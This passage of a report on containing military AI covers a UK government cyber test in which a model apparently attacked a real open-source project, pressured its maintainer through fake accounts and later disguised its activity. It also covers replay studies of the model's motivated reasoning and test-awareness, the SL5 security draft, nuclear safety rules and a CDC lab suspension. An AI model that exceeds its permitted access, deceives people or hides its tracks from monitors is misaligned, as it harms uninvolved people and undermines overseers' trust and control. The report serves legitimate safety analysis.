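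Horowitz's argument works best for faults that commanders can see. They soon lose confidence in a drone that misses its target, but two checkers that share an error will agree and look reliable until someone investigates the strike. Provisions in the annual defence bill, some from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would help by requiring the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and to share details of its AI safety tests.

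## The UK government test that reached a real software project

Armed forces rely on testing to reveal dangerous behaviour before a system goes into use, but a test can itself cause harm if it is not fully isolated. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how well AI models could attack computer networks. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to put malicious code into a real, unrelated software project.

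The institute uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. A model gets a task, such as retrieving a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an older one. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

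In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

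### What was connected

The institute ran the models on virtual machines that separated them from its own systems. This separation held, and no model tried to break through it. Systems outside the institute had much less protection, because staff had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. Evaluators commonly do this. The institute wanted to know the most a model could do, and a filter that stops an attack halfway hides whether the model could have finished it. UK AISI stressed that the public can't get the models in this state, but some customers can get something close to it. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to an invited group for defensive security work without the classifiers built into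 Fable 5, the version on general release, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The monitoring software on Claude Gov can't block anything either, so in this respect the test was closer to military use than to public use.

The written instructions also had gaps. They ruled out some actions, but nobody had told the models not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people. The institute had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed.

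The open internet also connected the test runs to one another. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. An armed force that compares models on a shared network could have the same problem without an internet connection, if one model can leave files where the next will find them.

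### Who noticed, and what changed

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test began checking within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The response was fast once the alarm was raised, but the activity had been under way since July 25. The alarm came from general network monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the test as it ran. The activity might have continued for longer if the model had used an ordinary connection throughout. People outside the test also helped contain it. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that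 in several cases the outcome had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute said it was also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It already used such network controls in all its other evaluations, so its tests of hacking ability had the weakest boundary. By August it had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the aim as an environment that prevents harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

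A test range can also be connected to outside networks when everyone believes it is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of its records, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Staff at a military range would therefore need to try to connect to outside networks from the test machines before each test.

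### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) examined whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so the model doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

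They then let the model continue, while another program with no internet access simulated the outside world's responses. They ran this continuation 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In separate trials, they asked the model about its situation instead.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16. (The count includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

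The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, or 12%. The order therefore had a much larger effect than any amount of information about the target. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. At 12%, there would be about a 92% chance of at least one attack in 20 runs that reached the same point, so a written prohibition is worth having but can't replace a network control.

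The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", treating the evidence in a way that favoured the conclusion that let it finish its task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 argued that signs of AI coding tools in the project showed that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such tools. It also argued that a responsible test would never direct it at a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. That argument assumes the attack was part of the test, which was the point in question. Such reasoning could also mislead monitors that rely on a model's own account of its actions.

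The maintainer in the replays was simulated, and a model that noticed this would have had some excuse for carrying on. But Mythos 5 suggested in only 9% of these runs that its tool results might be simulated, so this probably doesn't explain most of the attacks. The figure depends on the model's written reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify how faithful that reasoning is.

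### A bad boundary or a bad model

The open internet connection let the models reach strangers, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 reached them far more often than the rest. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. All seven had internet access, so unless the faulty task descriptions went mostly to Mythos 5, much of the difference must come from the model. UK AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

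In the replays, the researchers supplied much of the information missing from the original task and the attacks continued, which strengthens the case against the model. But the attacks fell sharply after an explicit prohibition, which suggests that the institute's original instructions were also at fault for not including one. Mythos 5 might well have obeyed a clear ban at the start, before it had spent days on the attack. The replays can't settle this, since they all begin with the attack under way and put the ban in a summary, not in the operator's instructions. The model's behaviour and the inadequate instructions probably both contributed. For containment, it matters more that blocking the connection would have protected the maintainer in either case.

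Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test of eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
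| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may attack once it is good enough to overcome them. Anthropic's newer models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did far better than Mythos 5. They also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognise tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about which it was, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

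Two of these newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, hardly ever launched an attack in the broader test, but in replays of the July attack both frequently continued what Mythos 5 had started. They did so even though they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. An armed force that lets one model take over another's unfinished work should therefore test the handover as well as each model on its own.

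### What a sealed military range would miss

Whoever builds the test range that NSPM-11 calls for will face the same choice as the institute. In a sealed range, a model works on copies of websites and networks, and staff or software play the people it meets. A model that misbehaves there can't harm people outside the test, and a foreign intelligence service can't watch the test over the internet. But the copies are incomplete and soon go out of date, and simulated people may not respond as real ones would. A model could therefore appear less capable or better behaved there than it would be in a war.

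The institute's follow-up work suggests that a sealed range is good at finding dangerous behaviour. Mythos 5 attempted the same kind of attack in 60% of the simulated challenges, with no risk to anyone. It is harder to interpret a test in which the model attempts no attack. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which would normally put the true rate below about 1% if the runs were independent, but this is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

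This problem is growing as models more often state that their surroundings are artificial. In the broader test, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. Mythos 5 made this mistake about the maintainer. A targeting model tested only in exercises might treat a real strike as another exercise. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to follow the researchers' advice to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model states that it is in a simulation.

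Opening a military range to the live internet would make tests more realistic, but only by exposing people who never agreed to take part. Staff can get some of that realism without a live connection by bringing in the tools a model needs before the test and recruiting volunteers to play the outsiders, using accounts and projects created for the purpose. They can also start from real records, as the institute did. Most models questioned their tool results less often in the replays, which began with a summary of real events, than in the invented challenges. An armed force could build similar tests from logs of past operations, but it would have to run them inside the enclave because the logs would be secret. Real records may not work for every model, since GPT-6 Astra questioned the replays so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

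## Security Level 5: a written specification for isolated AI data centres

The most detailed public plan for an isolated AI site is a draft standard called Security Level 5 (SL5). It was written mainly to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing model weights, and less to stop a model from attacking outsiders, as Mythos 5 did in July. Some of its requirements would also restrain a model.

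### RAND's five levels

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and draws on interviews with 32 experts to judge which attackers could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels to match five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

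| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only in ways that make copying hard |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
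| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices |

Level 3 requires two independent layers of defence, Level 4 requires four, and Level 5 requires eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, because RAND expects the best attackers to know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

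In 2024 RAND considered Level 5 "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought Level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has tested the highest one against a real attack. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even Level 2.

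### What the draft standard requires

In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a standard for the fifth level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

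The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Later versions will add the rest, starting from Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for Secret data. SL5 is meant to be stricter than Impact Level 6, as the Security Level and Impact Level numbers belong to unrelated scales.

The building must follow US rules for rooms used to handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Computers' faint radio signals and changes in power use can reveal what they are doing, so the site needs radio shielding and dedicated power-conditioning equipment. The racks that run the most valuable models need extra shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The draft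 leaves open how far separate secure areas may share power and cooling.

AI chips must be able to prove their identity, reject unsigned code, encrypt what they send to each other and block the host computer from accessing their memory. Current chips meet only some of these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the host's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't promise protection against physical attack. Designers have to include these features before a chip goes into production, so a buyer must ask for them years in advance. Staff would then test a sample of the delivered chips.

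An air gap surrounds the whole SL5 network. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including training systems. Every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs in an enclave, so nobody may write and run code there interactively. Each enclave stays in one building, but the wider network can span several sites. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even this would protect a long-distance link against a state.

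Outside data stays in a separate staging area while software screens it for poisoned training material and hostile instructions. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. According to the draft, the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The lists of numbers in the subliminal learning experiments would probably pass this screening.

Staff fall into five grades according to their access. Only those in the top grade may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need approval from two people. The company vets staff in the lowest grade again every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough. State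 control would reduce this problem, because governments already run security clearances.

Monitoring covers staff and outgoing data, which is searched for hidden messages. RAND also recommends placing software inside the protected system that constantly tries to contact the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed. Such software would probably have revealed the configuration mistake that left some of Anthropic's supposedly offline tests connected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. It adds that the cost of idle machines complicates decisions about how to respond to an attack.

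### Limiting how fast data can leave

Hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data should prevent the theft of a model's weights even if an attacker gets past every other defence unnoticed. The weights are very large and most of the model's answers are small, so a slow connection can carry the answers but would take too long to carry the weights.

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second can copy it in about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second the copy takes 93 days, and at 10 kilobits a second it takes 25 years.

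Thiergart and colleagues leave the data limit to each organisation, but RAND suggested some figures. At Level 4, all network connections together should carry no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or just under 13 kilobits a second. At Level 5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network by all routes combined, including discs and paper. For a one-terabyte model, this is looser than the Level 4 limit, presumably because several people have to review and approve each transfer.

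A thief may not need the whole file. Rounding each weight to four bits makes a model much smaller and usually leaves it working well. Even a quarter of the weights might give a thief some dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. The table applies this to a one-terabyte model and shows how much plain text each limit would let through, assuming 3,000 bytes a page.

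| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes | Pages of text a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 3.6 billion |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days | 3.6 million |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months | about 550,000 |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 2.5 years | 36,000 |

RAND itself considers an allowance of 50 gigabytes a month generous for a model of this size. A thief who could use all of it would have a useful copy in two months, so much of the protection would depend on the people who review the transfers.

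At 10 kilobits a second, 1,000 analysts could each receive 36 pages a day, which is probably as much as most would read. If the three million people with access to GenAI.mil shared the connection, each would get 36 bytes a day, or about six words. A 100-megabyte satellite image would take 22 hours to send, and nothing else could leave in the meantime. Compression would let more text through, but not enough to serve a whole department.

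The draft suggests ways to save capacity, such as summarising results inside the enclave and removing a model's written reasoning before sending its answer. Removing the reasoning makes oversight harder, because anyone who wants to read it to check on the model would have to do so inside the enclave.

The limits hamper training more than everyday use. Sites that train one model together must constantly exchange large updates, and the draft acknowledges that its limits may make this impossible. It suggests one workaround, which it calls speculative: carrying the updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they would be very effective and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

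A limit on outgoing data offers little protection to a small secret. A list of 1,000 informants, at 50 bytes each, would take 40 seconds to send over a 10-kilobit-per-second connection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) found that some of the techniques behind better models can also leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. For secrets like these, an organisation has to rely on vetting, separate libraries for each group of users and people who check what leaves.

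Small models are another weak point. A hypothetical drone model with 7 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and an attacker could copy it out over the same connection in about a month. The drone also carries a copy of the weights outside the building, and an enemy who shoots it down might recover them from the wreckage.

### Beyond theft

On paper, SL5 defends very well against intruders and protects large secrets such as weights. It does much less to limit a system's own actions or to stop AI systems from influencing one another, which are the other two aims of isolation.

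The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues say this version has no measures specific to such models, although many of the defences against spies would also work against them. An air gap would have kept Mythos 5 away from the real software project it attacked in July. A model that tried to send out its own weights would face the same limit as a human thief. Experiments that a model writes and runs itself must run in confined machines with few privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves. The shielding on the racks is partly a precaution against the model, since an advanced one might be able to send messages by varying the radio signals its hardware gives off.

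These measures don't limit the harm a model can do through the outputs its users want. Specifying a target's position to the nearest metre takes about 50 bits, so a connection of 10 kilobits per second could carry the coordinates of 200 targets a second. The draft doesn't add a requirement that a person decide before anyone acts on a model's answer, or a rule about when staff must shut a model down. An armed force would need separate rules for both.

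The draft also does little to stop AI systems from influencing one another. It requires different manufacturers for encryption devices but not different base models, so a site could use versions of one model for everything. One of its suggestions for saving outgoing capacity is to have a protected model send out plans for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out, which would increase the protected model's influence on the others. The screening of training data is aimed mainly at outside sources, so one model inside the site could still pass on its traits to another that trains on its output.

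*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in models, describes the task force's work as protection against theft and calls for broader standards. These would cover records of where training data came from, fingerprints for each version of a model, and checks that the weights in use are the approved ones. The SL5 draft lists integrity among its goals, but it has far more detailed measures for stopping weights from getting out than for establishing what they will do.

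### Government standards

By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to require SL5. The closest US government document, NIST's July draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares the risks of AI data centres with those of scientific supercomputers. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, supply chain and staff to related work. The public comment period ended on September 25. A final version would apply to national security systems only if the officials who set policy for those systems approved it. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

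Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies that a site meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this provides real assurance compared with government accreditation. Accreditation would give a private company a more independent checker, but a government that ran the site itself would be certifying its own programme unless outsiders could also check it.

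### Cost, time and the effect on research

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year national effort, beginning with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. The government would own the later full-scale sites and operate them with companies. Nevo estimated that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, but this figure seems to include the data centres themselves, so the extra cost of security is unclear.

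The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late to protect a company whose AI can do most of its research, which is the main purpose of SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably automate research before anyone reaches SL5 unless there is a change of course.

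Critics worry that strict security slows a developer's own research more than it slows rivals. Scientists would have to wait for tests and signatures before their code could access a model, and they might have to give up training across several sites. If only one company or country accepted these delays, it could fall behind its competitors.

Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. Preparation costs money but does not itself slow research, and it avoids a wait of several years if a model suddenly becomes important enough to protect. But this only postpones the slowdown. If a government activated SL5 because a rival was close behind, the delay would come when it would do the most damage.

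Security may still be worth the delay, because a stolen model can erase a lead much faster than slow research can. If a laboratory is six months ahead of its rival and strict security slows its work by 20%, its lead shrinks by 2.4 months over a year, to 3.6 months. Without security, it keeps the full six months unless the rival steals the model, which would reduce the lead to zero. Security therefore preserves more of the lead, on average, if the chance of theft during the year is above 40%. If security slows work by 5%, the threshold falls to 10%.

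This calculation assumes that security always works and that the rival can't catch up by learning the laboratory's methods, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of security. But it counts only the lead and leaves out what a hostile state might do with the stolen model. The result depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which is one of the things RAND's experts disagreed about most.

An armed force that only runs finished models has an easier choice. Its analysts mostly need text, which fits through a slow connection, and the limit on outgoing data doesn't affect incoming model versions. Those versions would still have to wait in the staging area for screening and tests.

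## Nuclear weapons and an Army germ laboratory: numerical limits and outside inspectors

SL5 is still a draft, but the US government has decades of experience in containing other dangerous things it owns. Its rules for nuclear weapons set exact limits on the chance of an accidental explosion, and the organisations that build and hold the weapons do most of the checking. Its rules for laboratories that handle deadly germs are less precise, but in 2019 a civilian agency used them to stop an Army laboratory's most dangerous work for months.

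### The limits on accidental detonation

US nuclear weapons must meet three numerical limits, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters:

- In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a plane crash or a lightning strike, it may not exceed one in a million per accident.
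- If the weapon's ordinary explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million.

The limits for normal conditions and accidents apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it. The handbook gives no number for the chance that somebody uses a weapon without orders.

Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, introduced these limits in 1968. Wolfgang (2012) quotes Walske's letter of March 14 in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*. Less than two months earlier, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs had crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland.

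Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that before then, agencies disagreed about what such a figure measured. Some estimated the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others also counted the chance of the accident. A figure might refer to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. One Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major earthquakes. It proposed a maximum yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb.

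Walske's wording specified the units, which matter because small risks add up across a stockpile. If each of 5,000 weapons only just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that at least one would go off by accident during its lifetime would be about 1 in 200,000.

### Barriers, signals and parts that melt

In early weapons, the nuclear material stayed outside the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could set off the ordinary explosive but not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the material inside, which made weapons easier to maintain and allowed missiles to carry them. Switches and sensors then had to keep electricity away from the detonators.

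In the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia, the national laboratory responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, studied how warhead parts behaved in fires and crashes. They found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that circuit boards could melt and form new connections. They filled a room with burned boards to convince visiting officials of the danger. Within two years they had a new approach to safety, based on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

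In weapon design, isolation means enclosing the parts that cause detonation in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. The barrier needs an entrance for a genuine arming signal, and the principle of incompatibility is that no other signal should open it. Many older bombs had switches that worked on 28 volts from the aircraft, so a short circuit could operate one. Newer weapons use strong links, which are rugged switches that respond only to a particular pattern of long and short pulses and lock if they receive a different one. The weapon doesn't store the pattern that signals human intent, so a person has to enter it.

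Inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier can survive, such as a long fuel fire. Designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails well before the barrier and the strong links. By the time they fail, the weapon can't work. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel padlock, because a fire melts the ice cream before it softens the padlock.

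### Arguing for a number that nobody can measure

Testing alone can't show that a weapon meets the one-in-a-million limit. If a part passes all *n* tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one in a million would therefore take about three million tests. Wolfgang gives a lower figure, tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but that is still far more than anyone would make for the weapons.

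The accident record helps even less. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even 32 identical trials would show only that the rate of nuclear detonation per accident was below about 9%, and these accidents were not identical. Several involved bombs with no nuclear material inside.

Engineers instead divide the problem into layers. About 3,000 tests can support a claim that a strong link fails in no more than one accident in 1,000. If a weapon has two such links and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third layer gives one in a billion. A Sandia tutorial, *Evolution of the Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Design Safety Principles*, accurately describes the result as safety that "can be asserted", since nobody has measured the combined failure rate.

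This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the links fail independently. The formula for shared errors between two AI models also applies to two strong links. If their failures have a correlation of 0.001, the chance that both fail doubles to two in a million. At 0.01 it is about 11 in a million, and at 0.1 about 101 in a million. A few thousand tests could not detect correlations at the lower end of this range, so engineers have to argue for independence from the design. They can argue this well because they know the temperatures at which metals melt and can show that the weak link should fail first in any fire.

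An accident in 1961 had already shown that one cause can make several layers fail. On January 24, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell out. According to a 1969 memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on the bomb whose parachute opened. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", prevented a detonation. Jones added that the switch had been enabled on several other flights because of shorted wires or human error.

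If each mechanism had a 1% chance of failing and all four were independent, exactly three would fail in about one accident in 250,000. At Goldsboro the failures were related. Sensors meant to detect a deliberate release could not distinguish it from an accidental one, so the fall itself could trigger them.

The Goldsboro accident is stronger evidence against the older method of relying on several switches than against the later, current design, which addresses this weakness. Few accidents have tested the newer design. A 2008 fire in a Wyoming missile silo did not damage the warhead, but nobody knew about the fire for five days.

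The method also has to cover accidents that nobody has thought of. In 1964, a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat. The designers had not anticipated that combination. Wolfgang argues that designers should therefore follow general principles instead of a list of expected accidents.

Weaver and Wolfgang both worked at Sandia, so they were explaining their own employer's method. Outside specialists seem to have been fairly satisfied too. At a 2012 workshop that the Union of Concerned Scientists helped run, most participants were more worried about cost, command and security than about accidental detonation. But the limits were slow to affect the weapons. The armed forces worried that extra safety devices would make weapons less reliable, and as late as 1990 only half the stockpile had the new features.

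### Two people, a code and a separate checker

The Pentagon relies on people and locks to prevent deliberate misuse of nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, at least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Both must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who merely watches would not count. The people who do this work must pass a background investigation, a medical check and an interview, and their superiors reassess them periodically.

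A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Missile, submarine and bomber crews also need a code from outside, which they receive once the President has authorised the weapon's use.

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) sets separate rules for software that helps to aim, arm or release a weapon. An organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer must check the most critical programs. The two can't belong to the same company. If both are in the government, they may share a superior only at the level of a major command's commander or an agency's director. The developer must wait at least three years before hiring a former checker for the same programme.

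The checkers assemble their own tools and keep their tests secret from the developer, and they must not reveal in fault reports which test found the fault. For the most critical software, they look for sabotage as well as mistakes, and they report suspected sabotage directly to the Air Force Safety Center, which grants the certification. At the end, they should rebuild the program from its source code and compare it bit for bit with the version the developer delivered.

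The software must require two separate human actions to launch or release a weapon, but only one to cancel. Commands that make the weapon safe take priority over all other messages. The manual also suggests adding a small device that deactivates every critical function if the main processor stops sending it a regular signal.

The Air Force has had trouble applying its own rules on independence. In October 2021, the head of the Safety Center's weapons division wrote a memo about the software checks that would allow the F-35A fighter to carry a new nuclear bomb, the B61-12. Its title included the words "Violation of Independence". According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024), the checkers had relied on the contractor's laboratory, staff and software. Officials said the Air Force had none of its own because the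 contractor owned the equipment.

The programme office and the Safety Center agreed how to proceed that December, and the division accepted the checks in July 2022. The Inspector General concluded that the checkers had stayed independent, but also that the rules did not define technical, managerial or financial independence. The public version of the evaluation leaves out much of the memo's criticism, so outsiders can't easily judge which view was right.

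The Air Force agreed to clarify the manual by April 2025. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day meeting at which more than 80 specialists, some from industry, worked on the new edition. The division's chief told them his team was there to help without "slowing you down". Developers know which rules are impractical, but they also have an interest in easier ones.

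### The halt at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, is the Defense Department's only laboratory equipped for viruses that require the highest level of containment, such as Ebola. It must register with the Federal Select Agent Program to work with the germs and toxins on a federal list of "select agents". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian public health agency, runs this programme with the Agriculture Department under a 2002 law (42 U.S.C. 262a). The CDC can therefore stop such work by suspending the laboratory's registration, even though it has no authority over the soldiers who run the laboratory.

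The laboratory's problems began in May 2018, when a flood disabled the base's steam sterilisation plant, according to Maryland Matters. The institute had to switch to a chemical system to treat the laboratory's wastewater. Emails that the CDC released under freedom of information law show its inspectors arranging a visit that month. They returned several times over the next year and coordinated some inspections with the Army's Inspector General.

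After another inspection in June 2019, the CDC suspended the registration on July 18 (Army Times, *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine*, 2019). The suspension was at the severe end of the available penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts violations into three levels, the most serious of which can lead to an immediate halt to some or all activities.

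Staff had not followed local procedures, workers in the containment laboratories lacked periodic recertification training, and the wastewater system did not meet federal standards. The institute had also reported two breaches. Mongilio (2020) reported that the CDC believed the breaches showed a failure to "implement and maintain containment procedures sufficient to contain select agents or toxins". ABC7's *CDC shut down Army germ lab health concerns* describes other documents that labelled some violations "serious". Several involved infected primates.

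The U.S. Army (2020) said that there had been no risk to staff, the public or the environment, and that nobody had detected infectious agents outside the containment areas. *Army biowarfare lab tests Ebola and plague failed safety inspection* (2019) also reported that the leaks were inside the laboratory. Both accounts are compatible with the CDC's findings, because a laboratory can have bad containment procedures for some time before anything escapes. The Army blamed many of the problems on the steam plant, which explains the problems with the wastewater system well, but not the missing training.

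The full suspension lasted about four months. In November 2019 the CDC allowed selected, extensively trained staff to conduct a few studies in specified laboratories, according to WFMD's *USAMRIID To Resume Partial Research At Its Labs*. Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies. CDC inspectors kept returning, and each visit led to permission for a little more work. The CDC fully restored the registration in a letter dated March 27, 2020, just over eight months after the suspension began.

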